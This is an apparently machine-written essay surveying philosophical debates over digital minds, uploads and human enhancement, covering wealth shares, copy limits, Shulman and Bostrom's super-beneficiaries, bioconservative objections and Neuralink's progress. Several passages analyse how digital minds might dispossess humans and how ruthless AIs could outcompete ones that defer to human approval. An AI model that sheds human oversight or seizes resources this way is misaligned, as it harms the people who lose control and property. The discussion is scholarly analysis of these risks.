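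People's security also depends on their share of wealth, because whoever can outspend the other side gains influence over courts, elections and armies. Digital minds have 9 times as much capital as humans at the start and 42 times as much after 50 years, which makes humans easier to rob. But the motive for robbery shrinks, because taking everything humans own would make digital minds 11% richer in the first year and only 2.4% richer in the fiftieth.

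The decline comes entirely from spending. If humans reinvested everything, they would keep their 10% forever, and if they spent all their returns, they would own less than 0.1% after 50 years. Faster growth could make saving easier. If wealth doubled every month, as in Hanson's forecast, a third of the returns would soon be more than anyone could spend on ordinary life, and Hanson expects slower minds to be more tempted to save. But people would have to invest in an economy that changed too fast for them to follow. They would probably leave the decisions to AI advisers, a small-scale version of the current dispute over how much to hand over to AI.

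### Property, reserves and limits on copying

The simplest way to share the world is for digital minds to respect the property humans already have. This requires no special treatment for anyone, but it does nothing for people who own very little. The usual proposal for them is a tax-funded basic income.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why a basic income would fail to support humans if digital minds could claim it too. If a fund can support 10 billion recipients, and 10 million digital minds double in number every month, they alone will exceed the fund's limit within ten months. Equal payments would then fall below what a human needs to live and keep falling toward the cost of running a program. Giving the money to whoever benefits most from it would be worse for humans, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind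 for a year.

If each copy of a mind gets a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election and controls taxes and property law.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. Before copying itself, a mind might have to post a bond large enough to support its copies, or obtain a permit under a quota. It might also have to share its vote with the copies. Applied to humans, rules like these would violate the freedom to have children. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, human societies would surely regulate the machine. Regulating copying therefore need not be discrimination.

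That seems a fair answer to the moral objection, but enforcement is a harder problem. Hanson points out that if some countries banned uploading, others would go ahead, and people might hide their copies with cryptography. A country with strict quotas would also grow more slowly than its neighbors. This is one reason Hanson prefers taxes to bans, although a tax has the same weakness if digital minds can move to a country that doesn't charge it.

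A reserve would set aside territory or resources for biological humans, perhaps the whole Earth, as in Bernal's "human zoo" and Moravec's expectation that AIs in space would leave the planet alone. Digital minds couldn't bid for the land, so its price wouldn't drive people out. Hanson thinks sending uploads off to space or the seas would be unwise, because neighboring nations go to war and segregated groups rebel more often than groups whose members live and work together. Living apart could protect humans from competition but leave them with few allies among digital minds.

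### How little would be enough?

Shulman and Bostrom also ask how much each side ought to get. They introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. A digital mind might qualify because it costs less to run, or because it lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Its makers might also give it pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom think people could build such beings, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined and called "utility monsters". Nozick used them as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving them everything.

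They compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Judged by total well-being | Judged from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far worse than B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Humans have nothing |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% or more as good as A |

Policy C does well by both standards because super-beneficiaries lose little by giving up 0.01%, and humans need only a limited amount to live well. Shulman and Bostrom argue that anyone unsure which standard is right, or worried about a conflict, should prefer C to a gamble between A and B.

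The 90% figure depends on an enormous increase in wealth. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity owns today. But in the calculation above, the world becomes only about 108 times richer in 50 years. Cutting humanity's share to 0.01% at that point would leave humans with about a hundredth of what they started with. The bargain is attractive only if humans keep a larger share until the world is rich enough for 0.01% to be generous.

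It also treats people as consumers. Someone who wants a good life for their family might rate C at 90% or higher, but someone who wants humans to have a say in the future would rate it much lower, because a 0.01% share would give humans very little influence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that describing a good division is easier than making sure the stronger side never breaks it.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals who use resources better than any human, yet expect them partly because digital minds will be numerous. A billion ordinary uploads could have a large combined claim without any of them being a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims can't add up to outweigh one person's claim to stay alive. They could reject the billion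 uploads' combined claim on those grounds, but not the claim of a single mind with vastly more at stake than any human.

### Would posthumans keep people they don't need?

Torres thinks none of these arrangements would last. Posthumans would run science, politics and the economy, so they would have no use for biological humans and would want the resources those humans consume.

On this argument, humanity is at risk even though the people building posthumans don't want it to disappear. Torres gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres doubts that Amodei would ever say in public that the species should die out, but expects it to die out anyway once posthumans are in power. Some posthumans might even think they had a moral reason to end humanity. Torres quotes the AI researcher Eliezer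 Yudkowsky wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

Torres is right that usefulness is one of the main protections people have now, and Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how people could lose it. But the conclusion follows only if nothing else would protect them, and at least three other things might: law, the small amount of resources needed to support humans, and the values posthumans start with.

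**Law.** Digital minds would have an interest in laws that protect owners who no longer produce anything, because those laws would protect obsolete digital minds as well as biological humans. Hanson asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight and take their property. They could probably do it if they coordinated, but short people have tall friends, and another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next. Most groups that could seize power don't try, because everyone belongs to some minority and wants a rule against robbing minorities. Digital minds would be obsolete within a year, and Shulman and Bostrom note that machine-level wages might be too low for obsolete digital minds to live on, as well as for humans.

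This is a good reply as long as the two groups stay mixed. It weakens if digital minds can agree on a rule that protects every digital mind, however old, and no biological one. Settlers in North America, for example, upheld property law among themselves while breaking treaties with the people whose land they wanted. Digital minds might not need to break the law to get people's land. If a government taxed land at 1% of its market value, and that value rose 108-fold while human wealth rose 25-fold, many people would have to sell.

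The reply also assumes that both sides start under the same legal system. Torres argues that people who hope for an AI-run utopia have hardly considered how power would change hands when almost nobody wants it to. Torres cites no survey to support the claim that practically all 8.3 billion people are opposed. But if even a large minority fought the transfer, digital minds might see biological humans as a defeated enemy, and Hanson's reasons for peace would no longer apply.

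Posthumans who had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving Earth to humans, because the planet catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Policy C, at one part in ten thousand, would give humans over 200,000 times that share.

Keeping humans would take so few resources that even a weak reason to do it would be enough. Posthumans might be curious about their origins, feel slightly guilty, or want a reputation for keeping promises in case they met somebody stronger. Torres's argument is strongest if posthumans have no such reasons. They might then destroy humans even though keeping them would take little, just as people destroy anthills to build houses although the ants need very little room.

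Digital minds would begin on Earth, where they would compete with humans for land, power stations and cooling water. Supporting humans would take the largest share of available resources in the early decades, before anyone had built much in space.

**Built-in values.** The most direct answer to Torres is to create posthumans who want humans to flourish. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that most digital minds have good lives and are motivated to uphold human rights and privileges, including when they design the next generation. They note that people already protect groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

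Uploads might need less engineering to care about biological people. An upload whose sister stayed biological would presumably still love her, and might for centuries. But the selection Hanson describes would work against such uploads, because lenders would prefer those who didn't send money to their relatives.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) makes the same objection about AI, comparing it to an experiment from the 1960s. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself. Shorter strands copied faster, so over many generations the strands lost most of their length, including the parts needed to infect a cell. AIs that don't respect human life and property might likewise outcompete those that do, and would then recycle human towns as raw material.

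How quickly this would happen depends on how much respecting humans slows growth. Suppose that considerate minds give 0.01% of their returns to humans, ruthless ones give nothing, and both otherwise grow at 10% a year. The ruthless minds would need about 76,000 years to double in size relative to the considerate ones. If consideration instead cut growth from 10% to 9%, for instance because humans had to approve important decisions, it would take about 76 years. So small gifts to humans could survive ordinary economic competition for a very long time, but human control probably couldn't. The calculation leaves out theft and war, and considerate minds would have to be strong enough, early enough, to stop ruthless ones from taking what they wanted.

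Giving minds the right values may also wrong them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of millions of years of processing, part of it in states resembling dreams or psychosis, before she can think coherently. The company then secretly tests her behavior in virtual situations. Confinement, surveillance and the rewriting of goals are ordinary safety techniques, but doing any of them to a human being would usually be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone has solved these problems.

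Shulman and Bostrom have a partial reply. Parents who engineered a child's desires would interfere with a character that would otherwise develop by itself, but a programmer building an AI has to choose some set of preferences, and may as well choose ones that lead to peace. A wish to respect humans could also be a small addition that causes no inner conflict. This reply is more persuasive for AI than for uploads, because an upload already has a person's values, and making it more loyal to biological humans would mean altering a person.

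## Why keep humanity biologically human?

Not creating posthumans is the surest way to protect people from them. Nobody would have to share land and votes with minds that copy themselves, or work out how to make those minds loyal. But humanity would also give up the longer lives and stronger minds that posthumans might have. People who oppose creating posthumans therefore usually argue that something about human beings as they are is worth keeping, even if creating posthumans were safe.

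The population of voluntary uploads is a good test of these arguments. Even if the uploads were conscious, remembered their lives and still loved their friends, some arguments would count against ending the biological species. Others require only that humanity has heirs of the right kind.

### Human nature and dignity

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers several "bioconservatives", people who oppose using technology to alter human nature. One is the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks we should respect our nature as a gift. He says that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too.

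Bostrom replies that nature also gives us cancer, malaria and dementia, and that murder and genocide come from human nature. Being natural therefore doesn't make a trait worth keeping. Kass can still argue that some natural traits are worth keeping, but then he has to say which ones and why.

Kass has done this for mortality, arguing in other essays that people live seriously because they know their time is short, and that someone who expected to live for centuries might never get round to anything. Yet global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and people don't seem to have become less serious. That isn't a perfect test, since much of the gain came from fewer children dying. Kass's argument is at most a reason to avoid guaranteed immortality, which nobody can offer because even an upload could be destroyed.

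Kass also predicts that people who master their own nature will become contented cows, like the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that these citizens are not posthuman. Their rulers stunt most of them before birth and train them not to want independence, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose. He accepts that some free people might degrade themselves, and would rather persuade them than ban the technology. Persuasion works if each person's choice is separate, but it wouldn't help much against the outsourcing in Bostrom's own 2004 scenario, where uploads have to keep up with their competitors.

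The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more worried about equality. He thinks all humans share an essential quality, "Factor X", which gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Bostrom takes the fear to be that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose their current status once enhanced people exist. He replies that societies can extend moral recognition to more people without taking it from others. Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people, and could extend it again.

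This history is encouraging but only partly relevant. Those groups had the same abilities as the people who excluded them, which was a large part of their case for equality. Posthumans would have greater abilities, and they or their admirers might claim a higher status for that reason, as McMahan's argument allows. Fukuyama is right that equality would be in danger if people tied rights to ability. But people could refuse to do so, just as democracies don't give clever people extra votes.

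"Dignity" can mean the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, or a kind of excellence that people have to different degrees. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have both. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes his use of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's work on the second kind, and objects that he doesn't address passages in which Kolnai warns against such a posthuman world. Whatever Kolnai thought, posthumans might lose some dignity of this second kind. We admire people who stay composed in grief or patient in illness, and beings who could adjust their moods at will might never need to do either. They might have other virtues, but we can't tell whether those would make up for the loss.

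The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing their children's genes. Children can argue with their upbringing and partly undo it, he says, but they can't argue with a decision made before they were born. He fears that knowing about the decision could limit how they live and damage relations between "free and equal human beings". Bostrom answers that children have no more choice when chance assigns their genes, and that health and intelligence give them more possible lives than they rule out. He points out that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children would suffer psychologically from learning they were conceived in a test tube. He adds that no one would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women if it turned out to make their children musical.

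These replies are good when parents choose something useful for almost any life, but weaker when someone chooses a temperament or a loyalty. The philosopher Hans Jonas called such power over descendants "the future bondage of the living to the dead", and Bostrom replies that descendants with better technology could reverse whatever they disliked. But if the designers had also chosen what their descendants would like, the descendants might never want to reverse it. This is mainly a problem for digital minds, whose makers could set their preferences directly. Neither Habermas nor Jonas gives a reason for an adult not to upload.

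### The encyclical

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV made a religious case for human limits in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching). According to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical about workers in the Industrial Revolution. Popes normally leave the presentation to a cardinal, but Leo presented it himself, with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah sitting beside him.

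The Church teaches that human beings have dignity because God made them in his image, so it doesn't depend on their intelligence or strength. The encyclical urges humility and warns against using earthly means to seek a transcendence that should come through faith. Leo compares that ambition to the promise made to Eve in the Garden of Eden, "ye shall be as gods". He writes of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human", which Sigal Samuel quotes in Vox as an example of the most common pro-human position. According to Samuel, that position accepts technology that treats disease but not technology that augments the species.

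Palladium contrasts this with Silicon Valley's "Promethean" humanism, which values the struggle to overcome limits. Amodei, for instance, hopes that AI will speed up medicine enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want.

Bostrom doesn't reply to the Pope's argument, because he explicitly sets aside the possibility that posthumans might offend a supernatural being. People who don't believe in God have little reason to accept the argument, and even believers might find that it rules out less than it seems to. If dignity doesn't depend on ability, a person with altered genes presumably still has it. Someone could accept another fifty years of life without wanting to be a god. Treatment is also hard to distinguish from augmentation, since a vaccine gives healthy people a resistance they never had.

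The religious case against uploading is stronger. Catholic teaching holds that a human being is a unity of body and soul, so leaving the body behind for good differs fundamentally from other alterations. This is one of the few arguments against uploading that would still apply however happy and loving the uploads were.

### A treaty to protect the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), Annas, Andrews and Isasi call for international law to prevent a new human species from arising. They argue that human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species, so techniques that could create another species threaten those rights. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they expect posthumans to see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans to attack first if they can. De Garis expected a war over artilects to start for the same reason.

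Annas and colleagues' draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require countries to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone has deliberately given an inheritable genetic change. No country could sign up to only part of it. They argue that a ban in one country would achieve little because scientists can move to another. Anyone who wanted to use these techniques would have to get the law changed first, which puts the burden of proof on them rather than the public. Annas and colleagues think only a body that represents everyone on Earth should make such a decision, and they see the United Nations as the only candidate. They accept that cloning might be justified if, for example, a catastrophe had made every human sterile.

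The draft convention bans much more than the creation of a new species. A fault in the SMN1 gene causes spinal muscular atrophy, and *Heritable human genome editing* gives the example of replacing the faulty gene in sperm before fertilization. The convention would make the resulting pregnancy a crime, even though the child would have the version of the gene that most people already have.

The draft's two main articles also don't cover most of the posthumans in this debate, because uploads, brain implants and AI involve no pregnancy. A violent split is also easier to imagine in these cases. Bostrom expects genetic enhancement to produce a continuum of people, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than two separate groups. Like Hanson, he thinks laws and institutions can keep such a mixed population at peace. Digital minds would fit much less easily into a continuum. Bostrom treats beings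 powerful enough to take over the planet as a separate case, and says their makers should have to show that launching them is safer than not launching them.

It also seems odd to protect people from discrimination by preventing their birth. The preamble to the convention warns that genetically altered people might be denied their rights, but the wrong would be done by whoever denied them. Annas and colleagues could reply that preventing a conflict is safer than trusting everyone to behave well. That is a reason to be careful about dividing humanity, but not a reason against changing all of it, because if everyone uploaded there would be no second group to fight.

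The United Nations never adopted such a treaty. In February 2005 the General Assembly's legal committee narrowly backed a declaration instead. McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that the declaration was not legally binding and that one diplomat called its wording intentionally ambiguous. Europe already had a treaty closer to what Annas and colleagues wanted. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, but the convention binds only countries that have ratified it.

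### Loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" defends giving special weight to human beings because they are human. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams starts by denying that anything has cosmic importance. That includes human beings, but it also includes reason, self-awareness and the ability to suffer, which other philosophers think matter more than species. We care about those properties and we also care about human beings, and Williams sees no reason why only our concern for the properties should count.

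Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are wiser and better than us. They either offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams doubts that philosophers who reject the human prejudice could refuse to help the aliens, since by those philosophers' own standards a refusal might be another self-serving prejudice. He thinks people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic group might resist a more powerful group trying to assimilate it. The aliens closely resemble the AI that successionists hope for.

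The usual objection is that loyalty to a species is like loyalty to a race. Williams answers that the two work differently in practice. Racists either give no reason for discriminating or give bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence. People openly give "It's a human being" as a reason and don't feel a need to back it up. The philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason, without making excuses. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work and how deeply people hold them.

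Savulescu's argument is stronger. The depth of an attitude explains why people keep it but doesn't justify keeping it, and Williams conceded that the difference doesn't prove the human prejudice innocent. The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* argues that racism typically rests on false factual beliefs, whereas a preference for one's own species need not rest on any. But racism without factual beliefs behind it would be no better. Researchers at the Oxford Uehiro Centre found that people who discriminate more by species tend to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. Their scale measures attitudes to animals, though, and a correlation can't show whether resisting a superior alien would be wrong.

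Williams also says that favouring humans over animals differs from racism because oppressed groups of humans eventually speak for themselves and demand their freedom, which animals never will. This difference matters more here because posthumans could make such demands, and perhaps AI could too. In this respect they would resemble the victims of racism more than animals do, so Williams's defence of favouring humans is weaker when applied to them than when applied to animals.

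*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, suggests that the real question is which group loyalties are acceptable. Most people think parents may put their own children first but may not enslave other people's. By that standard, humans needn't help anyone replace them, even with something better, but they would have to respect the rights of any digital minds that already existed.

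Loyalty to humanity may not be loyalty to biology either. Savulescu imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species can't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still think of them as human, because the idea of humanity that people care about isn't genetic. This reply saves Williams's view, but an upload who had lived among us for forty years would then have a good claim to the same loyalty. An AI built from scratch would have a weaker claim.

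### Kinship and shared history

In *why i am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) says she wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity. She grants that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have value. She argues instead from a preference for her own kind, which she says successionists ask her to give up.

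This doesn't commit her to keeping people as they are. She accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She compares replacement by AI to a story in which chimps farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept uploading if the uploads really were her family and lived equally real lives, but she doubts that anyone plans to build anything like that.

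One commenter replied that he also had a hardwired wish to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. So we shouldn't act on a preference just because it is natural. But a wish to hurt people is bad for its targets, while a wish to have descendants usually isn't, so there is less reason to suppress the wish for descendants. The same commenter could imagine AI successors that people came to love as they love grandchildren. Panickssery's argument would then be much weaker for the people who felt that way, but not for everyone else, who would have a fair complaint if others went ahead without them.

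Dean Ball appeals to history instead of family. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that in his October 2026 lecture at Harvard he defended "human chauvinism", the view that humans should stay in charge because they built civilization. In his view, AI may join the conversation, but it is still a "human conversation". The Harvard Salient objects that Ball says too little about what makes a human life good, and so gives people little reason to want human control. The argument may also weaken with time. If AI does most of the building for the next century, its own history will support a similar claim. Uploads would have the same history as everyone else, so the argument would apply equally to them.

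### Valuing what already exists

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after you died of old age. He thinks you would lose interest in much of what you do, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten your life. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in a cure that would come too late. In another case, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects widespread apathy and despair, and concludes that our projects depend on the existence of people we will never meet.

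Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler, points out that everyone knows humanity will end sometime, and most people carry on anyway. It isn't clear why an earlier end should make today's activities worthless. But many projects need someone to continue them, and Scheffler seems right about those.

People's projects depend on successors who would take them up, whether or not those successors have biological bodies. A historian could hope that uploads would read her book. She could hope for less from an AI with no interest in history, even if it was conscious and extremely happy. Scheffler's argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer biological humans to uploads, but it does give people a reason to object to successors who would drop everything their predecessors cared about.

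Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. His argument doesn't depend on showing that future people would benefit from being born. It also doesn't require us to create as many people as possible, because the right response to something valuable may be to look after it rather than multiply it. Frick is thinking of humanity as a species that can speak and reason, respond to moral reasons, and make art and science.

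Uploads would be enough if we should preserve those capacities, but not if we should preserve the particular species that has them. People who want to save the tiger wouldn't be satisfied with robots that hunted and purred the same way, partly because they value a wild animal with a long evolutionary past. It is less clear that people value humanity for its evolutionary past, at least more than for what humans can do. Frick's argument is a strong reason not to let humanity end with nothing to follow it, but a weaker one against uploading.

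### The reversal test

Some of these arguments might just reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them trade one for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although they had received it by chance.

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. If someone says that raising human intelligence would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming that intelligence is at or near the best possible level, and they ought to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

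There are legitimate explanations, such as that evolution might have struck a good balance if cleverer babies needed heads too large for safe birth. A change might also be risky or more trouble than it was worth. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and doctors cancel its effect with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and because the treatment is permanent, people will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to stop this. If so, it is hard to maintain that the higher level is itself worse, and the trouble of getting there can't be the objection, since the change happens by itself.

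This is a challenge for Kass. If living to 160 would make people less serious, he should explain why living to 40 wouldn't make them more serious, or why the added seriousness wouldn't be worth having. Annas and colleagues can pass the test more easily because they aren't defending any particular level of ability. They fear a division between two groups, which could result from either raising or lowering the abilities of half of humanity.

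The test applies less well to loyalty and final value. Panickssery wants her own family rather than better strangers, and she doesn't claim that her family has the best possible amount of intelligence. G. A. Cohen argued that it can be reasonable to keep a valuable thing even when you could replace it with something somewhat better. A friend is the obvious example. Jacob Nebel has used Cohen's idea to argue that favouring the status quo isn't always a bias. The test also requires something that can increase or decrease, such as lifespan or memory, and having a biological body isn't a matter of degree.

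Cohen's view covers only things that are already valuable, so it gives no reason to keep dementia. It also allows a large enough improvement to outweigh the loss of something valuable. Someone who relies on it has to admit that keeping humanity biological could leave future people much worse off than they would otherwise be, and argue that doing so is still justified.

### Humanism without a fixed human nature

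Some humanists want to defend humanity without claiming that it should stay the same. Samuel argues in Vox that "human" has never been a static category, since even farming reshaped our jaws by changing what we ate. Bostrom similarly argues that cities, supermarkets and literacy have changed us, and thinks a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman. He sees this as a reason to expect that further changes won't cost us our dignity. Samuel concludes instead that humanists need to decide which changes they want before successionists decide for them. Like Williams, Samuel thinks value is always value to someone, so humans needn't ask whether a cosmic judge would prefer AI.

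In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor says that contempt for humanity has become popular because people are tired and lonely and the institutions around them are breaking down. She thinks they mistake their contempt, a symptom of these conditions, for enlightenment. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objects that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human.

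But Vallor doesn't want the old humanism back. In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that it was unfair to animals and had a gendered and racialized picture of the human being. It also idealized a rational individual who needed nobody, and neglected the networks of care that hold communities together. Scholarly posthumanists make some of the same criticisms, but Vallor concludes that we should improve humanism rather than give it up.

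A humanist who starts from care would judge a brain implant by its effect on people's relationships and their control over their own lives, not by whether it was natural. This standard seems more useful than Kass's but less definite. It would probably count against an implant that made its owner dependent on one company, and it might allow uploads who looked after one another. Kass could object that humanists with no fixed limits might approve one reasonable change after another until nothing human was left. Vallor could answer that something human would remain if people still cared for one another.

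Her diagnosis doesn't fit all transhumanists. Someone who wants to upload because they are dying, or because their mother has dementia, may feel no contempt for humanity. They would still have that reason to upload if people were less lonely and institutions were stronger.

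## Why turn humans into something more?

The simplest reason to want enhancement is to live longer, as when a dying person wants to upload their mind. Other people support enhancement as protection, because they expect AI to leave unenhanced humans behind. A person can accept either argument without the other. Someone might want to live to 300 but doubt that a brain implant would protect anyone from AI, while someone else might dread the implant but accept it to keep humans in charge.

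### Would it be good for us?

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit greatly from growing into such a life. He doesn't think every posthuman life would be good. He also sets aside the cost, the risk and the effects on society, so trying to become posthuman could be a mistake even if he is right.

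He asks readers to imagine the change in stages. At first your knee stops hurting, you follow difficult arguments more easily and your friends find you more fun. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, feeling stronger than ever, and listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

Bostrom thinks most people already want the extra health, since they buy cars with air bags and expect higher pay for dangerous work. He cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the same survey, 64% said that living that long would be worth eating carefully, exercising regularly and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. The first question had asked them to answer based on what they expected old age to be like, so many of them may have been rejecting frailty rather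 than a longer life. This is decent evidence that people want a few more healthy decades, but little evidence of whether they would want very different minds.

Bostrom uses an analogy to argue for better minds. A tribe has always lived in a deep valley. One day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. Before anyone explores this land, the tribe can reasonably expect it to hold valuable things that the valley lacks. Posthumans would likewise have a far larger range of possible lives than we do, and it would be surprising if our range already included all the best ones.

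The larger range probably also includes lives worse than any of ours. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and the analogy doesn't show how to avoid them. The tribe can send out a scout, who comes home if the land turns out to be desert. Exploring enhancement likewise makes sense if people can try small changes and undo them, but it makes much less sense if the first big step is permanent.

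### How much of you would have to remain?

Joe Bloggs, Bostrom's ordinary man, might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But turning into Haydn might not be good for Bloggs, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Someone who became posthuman could keep all of these. Bostrom thinks the case that they would remain the same person, with the same life story, is strongest under seven conditions:

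1. The change adds or improves abilities without removing any.
2. It happens gradually, over a long time.
3. The person chooses each step freely and competently.
4. The new abilities leave room to use the old ones from time to time.
5. The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires.
6. They keep many of their relationships.
7. The change fits their life story and their idea of who they are.

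He doesn't require all seven. People move to other countries, change careers and convert to new religions, and he thinks technological changes should not have to meet a stricter standard.

The bioethicist Walter Glannon objects that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans don't stretch that far. Bostrom replies that, by that reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't make plans for decades ahead. He thinks any test of identity that implies a person wouldn't survive becoming posthuman also implies that a child doesn't survive growing up, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune.

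This is a good answer to the claim that any large change destroys a person. Bostrom goes further, saying that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to. We probably would, but that does little to show that becoming posthuman is good for us. If the members of some species normally stopped caring about their children at fifty, they might pity anyone who went on caring, but the change still wouldn't be good for a parent of forty-nine.

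### What Agar thinks we would lose

In *Humanity's End*, Agar accepts modest improvements but opposes radical enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond anything now possible. His main objection is that it could change what we value. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for another. A radically enhanced person might therefore lose interest in things that now make their life worth living. They might not miss those things afterwards, but that is no comfort to someone deciding now whether to give them up.

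Bostrom's own story gives this objection some support. Early on, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who discuss things that seem more important to you. By the age of 170, you speak a language that expresses thoughts unenhanced humans can't have, so an unenhanced husband could not follow the conversation.

Bostrom considers a marriage like this, in which Mr. Bloggs is devoted to his wife and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Bloggs overall, but calls this a special case because most people have made no commitment that a posthuman couldn't keep. But many people have relatives who would be hurt by being left behind, even if those relatives never asked for a promise. Families could avoid much of this hurt by changing slowly and together, so Agar's objection counts more against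 one person's sudden transformation than against a whole society's gradual one.

Longer life by itself seems least likely to cut people off from what they value, but Agar worries that it would make them timid. Someone with 1,000 healthy years ahead would lose 25 times as many years in a fatal car crash as someone with 40, and might be afraid to drive. People who lived that long would presumably build safer cars, but they might still give up mountaineering.

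### Merging with AI to keep up with it

The argument from safety starts with a prediction that AI will far surpass unaided humans. Kurzweil argues that humans should become part of that AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the neocortex to outside computers during the 2030s, and human intelligence to grow about a millionfold by 2045.

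Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" gives a political reason for merging with AI. If humans and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it is better for them to be on one team. Altman thought the merge could be electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He also thought it had already begun, because phones and social media were steering what people did and felt.

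Hudson (2017), in *were not in the merge*, doubted that the merge had started and pointed out that Altman's plan "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Altman explains why humans would want to be on the same team as a superintelligent AI, but not why the AI would want a much weaker partner.

Musk's stated reason for Neuralink is mainly speed. People type and talk slowly, and he thinks a much faster link would help them keep pace with AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he asked how it would feel to talk at a tenth of normal speed, and then to communicate up to 1,000 times faster. He predicted that implants would reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

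### Where brain implants stand in late 2026

Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024 and had 21 participants by January 2026. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms that seven of them had their operations in London in late 2025. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company counted more than 30 participants by November 2026. That month, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial of the implant, which is still experimental. Companies use these late-stage trials to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible.

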